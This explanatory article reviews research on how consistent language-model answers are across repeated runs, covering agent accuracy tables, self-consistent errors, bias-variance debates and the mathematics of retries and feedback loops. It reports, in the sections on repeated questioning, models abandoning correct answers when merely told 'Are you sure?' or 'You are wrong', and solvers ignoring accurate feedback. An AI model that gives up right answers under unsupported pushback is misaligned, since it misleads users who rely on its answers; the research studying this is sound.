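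Lyu and colleagues also ran a test that resembles one round of a feedback loop. Replacing the least consistent answers from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with correct ones raised accuracy more than replacing the answers with the lowest stated confidence. The test assumes a perfect corrector, so it only measures how well consistency locates errors.

### Agents: a better filter than a vote

An agent takes a series of steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tests whether agreement among an agent's runs still signals a correct answer. Aman Mehta gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions, each with ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at temperature 0.7, making 8,000 runs in total.

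The first two columns of numbers below compare questions where the ten runs followed one or two different action sequences with questions where they followed four or more. The other columns compare a single run, a vote among three runs, and a rule that gives an answer only if all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy, 1–2 sequences | Accuracy, 4+ sequences | Single run | Vote of three | All three agree | Share of questions answered under that rule |
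|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Models were 82% to 87% accurate on questions where their repeated samples were consistent, and 41% to 65% accurate where the samples varied. Yagubyan found a similar link between consistency in the order of tool calls and success on office-style tasks.

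Difficulty could produce such a gap on its own. An easy question may need one obvious search, so the runs look alike and are all correct. To check this, Mehta sorted the questions into difficulty levels by the four models' average accuracy and compared questions within each level. On the 132 easy questions, the gap fell from 45 points to 17 for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5 and from 18 to 11 for Llama. It disappeared for Claude, which was right more than 90% of the time on these questions whether or not its runs varied. On the 32 medium questions, the gap was between 6 and 34 points, though some of the groups compared had as few as six questions.

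After a further test adjusted for difficulty across all 200 questions, the link between varied runs and wrong answers remained moderate for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and disappeared for Claude. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences in question difficulty.

On the 36 hardest questions, the gap reversed for three of the four models, which were 4 to 6 points less accurate on consistent questions. This was partly because the matching rule rejected some right answers, as the previous section explained. When Mehta switched to a rule based on how many words an answer shares with the key, all four models scored 9 to 16 points higher on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones.

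Most of the consistent answers to hard questions were still wrong under either rule. This is partly by definition, since a question counts as hard only if the models usually get it wrong. When a model's ten runs on a hard question varied, at least one was right in 39% of cases.

#### What to do with the disagreement

Voting barely helped these agents. Voting over three runs beat a single run by 0.1 to 2 points. Even with ten runs, the largest gain was 4.4 points, for Llama, and Gemini's score fell slightly. Mehta contrasts this with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier work on voting, and suggests that an agent's first wrong search leads repeated runs to the same wrong answer. That may be right, but the earlier work used 40 samples, older models with more room to improve, and different tasks, so the contrast doesn't show that taking several steps caused the smaller gains.

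Answering only when three runs agreed worked better, raising accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models but by only about 1 point for Gemini. It also left 35% to 46% of the questions unanswered. A rough estimate from the table is that a vote of three would have been right on about 62% of those questions for Llama, 70% for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 73% for Claude. Some of the runs may have disagreed only in wording.

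A feedback loop that sent only the disputed questions back for another attempt would mostly be retrying questions that had already been answered correctly.

A common measure of a warning signal is AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The best consistency measure for each agent scored between 0.62 (Claude) and 0.78 (Gemini). In a smaller comparison without Gemini, consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74, while the model's ratings of its own confidence after each run scored 0.48 to 0.55.

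The filter fails when all the runs share a mistake. Of the questions that Claude got wrong by a vote of ten runs, 61% had runs that followed only one or two action sequences. The figure for Llama was 25%, and the same calculation gives 46% for GPT-5 and 32% for Gemini. Claude was the most accurate of the four, but its errors were the hardest to detect by comparing repeated runs. It also made these consistent errors on 10% of all questions, compared with 5.5% for Llama.

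### Errors that every run repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study the extreme case, which they call a *self-consistent error*. They take a model's greedy answer to a factual question and sample 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing.

By the formula in the previous section, a model that gives the same answer in all 15 samples might still give a different one up to 18% of the time. Some of these errors might therefore not have been unanimous with more samples or a higher temperature.

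Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The difference between Claude and Llama in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* fits this pattern. However, the nine models all date from 2024, and neither study tested the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

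Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. Semantic entropy, which uses differences in meaning between samples as a sign of error, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because the samples behind a self-consistent error never differ in meaning. Samples behind a correct answer sometimes do, so a detector that relies on variation can rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than self-consistent errors.

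Methods that don't use resampling were also worse at detecting self-consistent errors, which is more surprising. When Tan and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true, the AUROC for these errors was 0.53 to 0.75. They also trained a small classifier to detect errors from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On questions from the dataset used to train it, the classifier scored 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent ones. The activations seem to contain less evidence of an error when the model makes the same mistake every time.

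#### Why a second model helps

Repeated runs of one model share all its gaps and misconceptions. A model from another developer was trained on a different mix of text, so it may not have the same ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Tan and colleagues used this by giving the first model's answer to a second model and training another classifier on the second model's activations. Combining the two classifiers improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models tested, on both sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama-3.1-70B as the second model. It rose to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead, so the second model doesn't have to be the stronger one.

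The evidence from coding agents is less encouraging. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 real software bugs, with five attempts per model at each bug. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, and 44% of the fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, it submitted five fixes and all five failed. The same thing happened on 33 bugs for Llama 4, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini more often ended its runs without submitting a fix.

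The overlap Mehta reports implies that Llama 4 also failed on 17 of the 19 bugs that GPT-5 failed on. Llama 4 failed so often that 12 or 13 of these would overlap by chance, so the excess is real but modest. All four models failed on 8 of the bugs in every run. Mehta attributes such failures to bug reports whose obvious reading suggests the wrong fix.

This overlap and the much smaller 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found measure different things. The overlap includes cases where two models fail the same software test with completely different fixes, whereas the 9.6% includes only cases where they give the same wrong answer. A trivia question also has many possible wrong answers, which makes a match unlikely. A second model that is wrong in a different way can still object to a bad answer, but it can't supply the right one.

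Mehta also argues that an agent that fails all five times is rebuilding the same wrong fix. The failed fixes were far more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, with text overlaps of 0.18 to 0.39 against 0.01. But any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same part of the program, which would raise the overlap even between different fixes. The failed fixes were also far from identical. Mehta found that asking the agent to explain the bug before editing didn't help. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

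A second model may also become less useful as models improve. Hägele and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that larger and more capable models make increasingly similar errors.

### Do better models make more consistent errors?

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, reports results that seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variation between runs) was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

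Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on a general-knowledge test, using the length of the largest model's reasoning to sort the questions by difficulty. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy.

The easy-question result agrees with the finding of Tan and colleagues, whose short factual questions are probably more like the easy questions than the hardest ones. If inconsistent errors disappear and self-consistent ones remain, the remaining errors vary less. But the two studies could show opposite trends even on the same questions, because one counts errors of a certain type and the other calculates a share of total error.

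Suppose two models each answer 100 questions repeatedly. In every run, both get 55 right and give the same wrong answers to 5. On the other 40, the smaller model gives the right answer in 20% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 80%, while the larger model does the reverse.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent errors | 5 | 5 |
| Inconsistent errors, if the greedy answer is the most common one | 40 | 0 |
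| Agreement score on the 40 questions | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total error (squared-error version) | 74 | 26 |
| Error-incoherence (squared-error version) | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Error-incoherence (Kullback–Leibler version) | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Tan and colleagues would count all of the larger model's errors as consistent, but those errors are much more incoherent than the smaller model's by the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The two models' answers vary by exactly the same amount. The larger model's error-incoherence is higher because its usual answer to those 40 questions is right, so the same variation makes up a larger share of a smaller total error.

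The last row uses the version that Hägele and colleagues mainly report. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), an October re-examination of their method, shows why it behaves as it does when each run gives a single letter. Bias and variance on a question are then approximately

bias² ≈ (pₘ − pᵣ)L and variance ≈ (1 − pₘ)L

where pₘ is the share of runs that give the most common answer, pᵣ is the share that give the right answer, and L is a constant. If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the bias is zero. All the error on that question then counts as variance, even if the model departs from the right answer in only one run out of a hundred.

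*An Investigation of Model Coherence* concludes that this alone can produce the reported trend with model size. As models improve, their most common answer is right on more questions, so less of their error comes from bias and more from variance. The squared-error version shows similar patterns, but they don't settle whether this effect explains the trend, because the table shows a weaker form of the same effect in that version.

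*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a share does not measure the size of the errors. In the table, total error fell from 74 to 26.

The finding about longer reasoning is harder to explain this way, because models tend to do worse on the questions they reason about for longest, and their most common answer is presumably right less often. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments also fit conclusions other than the paper's, and it focuses on how the paper groups questions by reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping also selects for difficulty, so they split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, with little difference in accuracy.

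When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, however, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4, so reasoning for longer does not necessarily make answers less consistent. An unusually long run may instead be a sign that the model has gone off course and is trying one approach after another.

Combining answers can reduce only the part of the error that comes from variation between runs. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a difficult science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same. They add that agents often can't use this method because real-world actions may be impossible to undo and retry.

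## How consistency changes the odds of a successful retry

Unlike a vote, a feedback loop can reject a mistake that every run shares and ask for another answer. Simple arithmetic shows how consistency affects the chance that the next answer is right. The simplest case assumes that the model ignores rejected answers and that the feedback is always correct. Changing either assumption changes the result a great deal.

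### Independent retries with a true verdict

Suppose the checker is always correct, the loop stops at the first right answer, and each retry is an independent draw from the same answer distribution, as if the model had never seen its rejected answers. The chance of success within k tries is then pass@k.

The table compares Model A, Model B in its most variable form (a 60% chance on every question) and a third model in between, which also averages 60%.

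| Model | Chance of success per try | pass@5 | pass^5 | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% on 60 questions, 0% on 40 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| In between | 90% on 60 questions, 15% on 40 | 82% | 35% | 0.56 |
| Model B | 60% on all 100 | 99% | 8% | 0 |

A question with success chance p stays unsolved after k tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For any k above one, this curve is convex (it bends upwards), so an easy question and a hard one stay unsolved more often, on average, than two medium questions with the same average success chance. With two tries, questions at 90% and 10% stay unsolved 1% and 81% of the time, or 41% on average, while two questions at 50% stay unsolved 25% of the time. Spreading success unevenly across questions therefore lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. It raises pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, because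 pᵏ is also convex. With exactly two tries, pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the average accuracy, so at a fixed accuracy one falls by as much as the other rises.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the pass@k half of this and call the shortfall a "correlation tax". The other half follows from the formula in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which averages pᵏ over the questions. The intraclass correlation in the table measures how uneven success is across questions, and equals the variance of the success chances divided by a(1 − a), where a is the average accuracy. Bay and Yearick also examined logs of real runs and found almost no further dependence between attempts at the same question, which supports the assumption of independent draws.

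Real benchmarks contain questions of every difficulty, and the hardest ones slow the gains from retrying. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes pass@k as an average over a benchmark's mix of success chances. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the case where these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.6 and 0.4, most questions have a success chance near 0 or 1, and the average is still 60%. About 17% of questions then remain unsolved after 5 tries, 11% after 10 and 3% after 100, while Model B would have 0.01% left after 10.

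The comparison between Models A and B holds accuracy fixed, but a real change to a model may also change its accuracy. If training made Model B perfectly consistent and raised its accuracy from 60% to 70%, the chance of success would be higher with one try but lower with five (70% instead of 99%).

### Rewording the question between attempts

A model's success can depend heavily on a task's wording, so rewording the task is one way to vary the answers. In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) built a program called the Variator to do this. A language model rewrites the task k times, with a new backstory and terminology, and attempts each version once. The baseline attempts the original wording k times.

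In one coding problem, the task is to find how many colours a row of n segments can have if certain segments must match. OpenAI's o3-mini solved the original version in 63% of attempts, a version about a mosaic craftsman in 28%, and one about a spaceship corridor in 80%, although experts judged the mosaic and spaceship versions equally difficult.

The theorem assumes that rewording a question shifts its success chance by a random amount between −w and +w, cut off at 0 and 1. If the chance starts at 0%, half of the rewordings leave it there and the other half raise it by w/2 on average, so the mean chance rises to w/4. With w = 0.2, that is 5% per try, or a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries on a question that the original wording never solves. A question at 100% falls to 95%, which hardly matters when only one of ten tries has to work. For questions that start between w and 1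 − w, neither the mean nor pass@k changes. Rewording helps in this model because it makes success less uneven across questions.

The guarantee depends on every question having some wording that the model can solve. If a question has none, ten rewrites produce ten failures.

Dalal and colleagues tested the method on 60 competition-level programming problems. The "public" rows below use the published problems, which the models may have memorised. The "private" rows use a rewritten version of each problem with a middling success rate instead of the original.

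| Model and problems | One try, same wording | One try, reworded | Ten tries, same wording | Ten tries, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public | 29.8% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 44.6% |
| o3-mini, public | 57.1% | 55.3% | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, private | 26.2% | 26.5% | 40.8% | 44.7% |
| o3-mini, private | 56.4% | 55.3% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

On the public problems, rewording lowered the success rate for one try and raised it by less than a percentage point for ten tries. Experts found that about 6% of the coding rewrites they checked were not equivalent to the original problems, which may explain some of the loss.

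The private gains look better, but part of them probably comes from the estimation method. Dalal and colleagues calculated pass@k from each problem's estimated success rate, using 20 attempts for the baseline and 480 for the rewordings. Because pass@k is a concave function of the success rate, noisy estimates understate it on average, and fewer attempts make the understatement larger. A problem with a true 5% chance per try has a 40% chance of success in ten tries, but estimates based on 20 attempts would average only 34%.

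### Excluding answers that the checker has rejected

Independent retries waste attempts on answers that have already failed. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time, other wrong answers 2% of the time and the right answer 3% of the time. If a checker rejects the usual answer, an independent retry still has a 3% chance of success.

Now suppose the model never repeats the rejected answer and keeps the others in proportion. The remaining 5% becomes the whole distribution, and the right answer's share of it is 3/5, or 60%. In general, if the rejected answers had a combined probability R, the right answer's chance rises from p to

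p′ = p / (1 − R)

Matching that single retry with exclusion would take about 30 plain retries. In 28% of cases, 25 plain retries would all give the rejected answer.

Excluding a wrong answer helps more when the model strongly prefers it. If the rejected answer had a probability of only 50% and the right one still had 3%, excluding the rejected answer would raise the chance of success to just 6%. A consistent model's success on a retry therefore depends on whether it can drop its usual answer and how the right answer ranks among the alternatives. Repeated sampling may reveal very little about that ranking, because ten identical runs contain no alternatives.

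The chance that one retry succeeds is therefore a product:

chance of success = (chance of dropping the rejected answer) × (chance that the new answer is right)

For the plain retry, this is 5% × 60% = 3%. If feedback made the model drop its answer half the time, the result would be 30%. Real models can fall well short of fully excluding the old answer. In a four-option test in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), most of the models that were told they were wrong scored below 33.3%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the other three options.

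#### A lower limit on repetition

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, show that low entropy forces plain retries to repeat themselves. The collision probability, which is the chance that two independent draws match, satisfies

Σₐ pₐ² ≥ 2^(−H)

where H is the entropy in bits. The proof is short. The left side is the average probability of a randomly drawn answer, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which here is −H. The two sides are equal if all the answers that occur are equally likely.

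If we treat the last 2% in the 95–3–2 example as a single answer, the entropy is 0.33 bits. The bound implies that at least 79% of pairs match, and 90% actually do.

However, high entropy doesn't guarantee variety. A model that gives one answer half the time and spreads the rest evenly over 4,096 others has an entropy of 7 bits. The bound is below 1%, but 25% of pairs of answers still match.

Liu and colleagues propose the bound to explain repetition they measured after reinforcement learning. The bound applies only if the answer distribution stays the same between turns, so it doesn't prove that a low-entropy model will repeat a rejected answer in a feedback loop.

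#### The best strategy that uses history

Liu and colleagues also compare two kinds of strategy. An independent strategy draws every answer from one fixed distribution, while a history-using strategy can choose each answer based on all the earlier answers and feedback. A history-using strategy does not have to use the history, so every independent strategy also counts as one. The best history-using strategy therefore succeeds within k tries at least as often as the best independent one.

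This theorem compares the best possible strategies and doesn't guarantee how a particular model will perform. If seeing its own earlier answer made the model in the example repeat it 99% of the time, a retry would succeed only 0.6% of the time, and the user would do better to start a new conversation. Liu and colleagues then give a formula in which every later try is at least as likely to succeed as an independent one, but they assume this rather than derive it.

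### Feedback that can mislead

With a true verdict and a loop that stops at the first right answer, changing an answer carries no risk. Suppose instead that the loop continues whether or not the answer is right, and that the feedback is sometimes false. Let r be the correction rate, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right in one round, and b the abandonment rate, the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. If a share a of the answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

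a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong answers that the model corrects. Accuracy stops changing when gains and losses are equal, which happens at

a\* = r / (r + b)

Each round multiplies the distance from a\* by 1 − r − b. These formulas assume that both rates stay the same in every round. Here is what they give for a model that starts at 60%:

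| Correction rate | Abandonment rate | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 65% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 63% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 59% | 56% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 67% | 84% | 92% | 95% |

Halving both rates, as in the second row, makes the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. It takes longer to reach 80% but converges to the same level. The third row lowers only the rate at which the model changes wrong answers, and the fourth only the rate at which it changes right ones. Both of these changes alter the level the loop converges to. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems, where corrections are rare, a model that also seldom abandons right answers will still converge, but slowly.

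Suppose each round discards the old answer and samples a new one. The in-between model from the first table would then correct 26% of its wrong answers and abandon 17.5% of its right ones, and its accuracy would stay at 60%. Model B's rates would be 60% and 40%, and Model A's would both be zero. More consistency across fresh runs therefore lowers both rates, as general stubbornness does. This link is less certain once the model sees its earlier answer, because consistency across fresh runs doesn't always match persistence in an earlier answer.

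#### Why general stubbornness cancels out

Extending the product from the previous calculation explains why only selective stubbornness changes the long-run result:

- r = (chance that the feedback challenges a wrong answer) × (chance that the model drops it) × (chance that the new answer is right)
- b = (chance that the feedback challenges a right answer) × (chance that the model drops it)

If the model is equally likely to drop right and wrong answers when the feedback flags them, the chance of dropping a flagged answer is a factor in both r and b, so it cancels in r / (r + b). Long-run accuracy then depends on how well the feedback picks out wrong answers and how good the replacements are.

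Feedback gives the worst results when the user challenges every answer, right or wrong. Suppose the model is equally likely to drop a right or a wrong answer, and a replacement for a wrong answer is right with probability q. Long-run accuracy is then q / (1 + q), which can't exceed 50%. With five options, a model that switches at random to one of the other four has q = 1/4 and a long-run accuracy of 20%, the same as guessing.

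#### The starting accuracy

Over a limited number of rounds, whether general stubbornness helps or hurts depends on the model's starting accuracy. Suppose that in each round a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it gains from each round, so stubbornness slows its improvement. If it starts at 90%, it falls to 87.5% after one round, and halving both rates would limit the fall to 88.75%. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule that an answer should be revised only if its chance of being right is below the long-run accuracy, with an allowance for error in the estimates.

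Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition for a net gain as

r > b × a / (1 − a)

For a retry to raise accuracy, a model that is 75% accurate has to correct its wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate at which it abandons its right ones. At 95% accuracy, the ratio has to be more than 19, and a model that abandons more than about 5.3% of its right answers loses accuracy even if it corrects every mistake. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

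Accuracy before and after a round isn't enough to calculate how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones. Reitich illustrates this with published results in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 could have abandoned 8 right answers and corrected none, or abandoned 17 and corrected all 9 of its mistakes. These totals fit a correction rate of either 0% or 100%, so an experimenter has to track each question separately.

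### The rates in repeated questioning

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, estimated these rates from real conversations. They asked multiple-choice questions at temperature 0, then sent the same follow-up nine times, whether or not the answer was right. The follow-up was "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", none of which added new information.

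They treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of being right on the next turn depends only on whether the current answer is right. They counted how often right answers became wrong and wrong ones became right in 80% of the questions, then used those rates to predict accuracy on the remaining 20%. The results below are for five-option maths questions.

| Model | Follow-up | First answer | Lowest accuracy in ten turns | Predicted long run |
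|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Think again" | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Think again" | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |

For Gemini, "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy the least within ten turns but has the lowest predicted long-run accuracy. Assuming that the lowest accuracy came on the last turn, the table implies that Gemini abandoned about 3% of its right answers per turn and corrected about 1% of its wrong ones. It rarely changed an answer, but the changes were mostly for the worse. "You are wrong" caused more changes and brought accuracy down to its predicted long-run level within the ten turns. The 25.8% predicted for "Are you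 sure?" is less certain than the other figures because it extrapolates far beyond what He and colleagues observed.

GPT-4.1-nano's predicted accuracy after repeated claims that it was wrong is 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from random switching. Random switching can also raise accuracy if a model starts below chance. He and colleagues suggest that this explains GPT-4.1-nano's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where it started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points over the conversation.

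GPT-4o was more selective about which answers it abandoned. In a six-turn version on general-knowledge questions, it was told at each follow-up that it was wrong and asked a reworded question. Its predicted long-run accuracy was about 83%, down from nearly 90% but far above the 50% ceiling for a model that abandons right and wrong answers at the same rate. The 83% figure implies that GPT-4o corrected wrong answers at about five times the rate it abandoned right ones.

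The predictions were closer for some models than for others. With "Think again", predicted and actual accuracy on the tenth turn differed by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.8 points for Gemini, which is large next to a total fall of about 10 points. Matching the average curve is a fairly weak test, because many processes that level off would produce a similar curve. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may have quite different rates.

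### Where constant rates fail

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for constant rates. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in one round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight datasets. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. For Llama-3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant, and accuracy approached the same final value whether 0% or 100% of the first answers were right.

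This method made constant rates more likely, though, because the model saw only its latest answer in each round. When a model sees the whole conversation, a fifth challenge may have a different effect from the first.

The rates can also change from round to round because questions differ. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and never abandons a right answer. In each round, it has a 40% chance of correcting each of 20 mistakes and no chance of correcting the other 20. Its average correction rate falls from 20% in the first round to 15% in the second, because it has already fixed some of the correctable mistakes. Accuracy never exceeds 80%, whereas a constant 20% rate would raise it to 96% after ten rounds and eventually to 100%. Model A's 40 permanent failures are an extreme case of this.

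Some measurements show this kind of stalling. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round of reflection and hardly more afterwards. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining errors each round, it would have corrected 49% by the third. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through round three, reaching 68% and 61%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips, which are easier to repair, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

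How often a model corrects wrong answers and abandons right ones also depends on what it receives. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution from a Mistral model for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and abandoned 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. In a programming test, revision broke 28 working programs out of 357, and 100 when material from another model was added.

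An average rate can therefore predict poorly when the mix of tasks changes. Reitich estimated the rates separately for arithmetic problems of different depths, which reduced the average prediction error when their proportions changed. *MarkovScale* trains small neural networks to predict the initial chance of success and both rates for each question. If the predicted chance is already at or above the long-run value, the system keeps the first answer and skips the loop.

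## What models do after correct feedback on a wrong answer

The retry calculation depends on how often a model drops a rejected answer and how often its replacement is right, and both rates can only be found by experiment. *Feedback Friction* measures their combined effect in a loop where the feedback is about as good as an experimenter can make it.

A solver model attempts a problem, receives feedback if its answer is wrong, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Each prompt contains all the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The loop stops at the first right answer, so accuracy cannot fall.

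The experimenters compared three grades of feedback. The lowest is only a verdict of right or wrong. In the middle grade, the solver is given the right answer in a separate prompt and explains its own mistake. In the highest, GPT-4.1 mini is given the right answer and writes the explanation instead. Both explainers also receive a worked solution if the dataset has one, and a filter masks the final answer if an explanation reveals it.

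The nine tasks were two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two trivia sets (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA) and two kinds of five-digit multiplication, one in base 16. The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before answering.

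### How far the solvers fell short

The experimenters compared each solver with a *target accuracy*, which they define as the accuracy of an ideal model that incorporated all the feedback. They give no formula, but they note that poor feedback lowers the target, which suggests that it counts the problems the solver got right plus the unsolved ones where the feedback was good enough to use. If a solver finishes with 80 of 100 problems right, and bad feedback or a faulty question explains 5 of the 20 failures, its target would be 95%.

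With the best feedback, accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% below the target on AIME, or about five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude were close to perfect on ordinary multiplication, but no solver got above 20% on multiplication in base 16.

Better feedback still helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME was 47% when it was told only whether its answers were correct, and 73% when it received explanations from GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA, those explanations raised the three Llama models' accuracy by 7 to 13 points.

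The experimenters had another model, o4-mini, read Claude's failed attempts and choose a reason each problem stayed unsolved. The table shows the share of failures that o4-mini attributed to *feedback resistance*, meaning the solver didn't follow clear and accurate feedback.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
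| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. But some of these percentages are probably based on very few problems. The 85.7%, for example, could be six failures out of seven.

The "resistance" label may also cover solvers that accept a correction but can't carry it out, not just those that ignore it. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was long but contained little more than a verdict. It mostly advised Scout to work out which crop came first and offered no facts about any other crop. Scout chose wheat again.

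### Rejected options that come back

The multiple-choice tests give clearer evidence that solvers repeat themselves. MMLU and GPQA have four options, and MMLU Pro has up to ten. A solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right within ten attempts, even if it understood none of the feedback.

The solvers often stayed with one or two options for round after round. The experimenters had worried that they would instead inflate their scores by eliminating wrong options. When told only whether its answers were right or wrong, Llama 4 Maverick reached a final accuracy of about 86% on GPQA. On roughly one question in seven, it used up its attempts without choosing the correct option out of four, though in some of these cases the software may have failed to read its answer.

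The three Llama models mostly got stuck on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model failed to solve, all three failed on only 2. The overlap was 1 of 141 for five-digit multiplication and 5 of 14 for AIME. A rejected answer that one model keeps repeating may therefore be easy for another model to avoid. Tan and colleagues similarly found that two models rarely share the same self-consistent error.

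### Forcing the solver to try something new

The experimenters tried two remedies on Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The first raised the temperature by 0.15 each round, starting from 0. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved because many problems have far more possible wrong answers than right ones.

The second method kept the rising temperature and added a filter. In each round the solver produced 25 answers, and the software discarded any that had already failed and submitted one of the rest at random. This helped more than raising the temperature alone, on both multiple-choice and open-ended tasks, as expected from the earlier calculation for excluding rejected answers. Accuracy still stayed below the target on every dataset.

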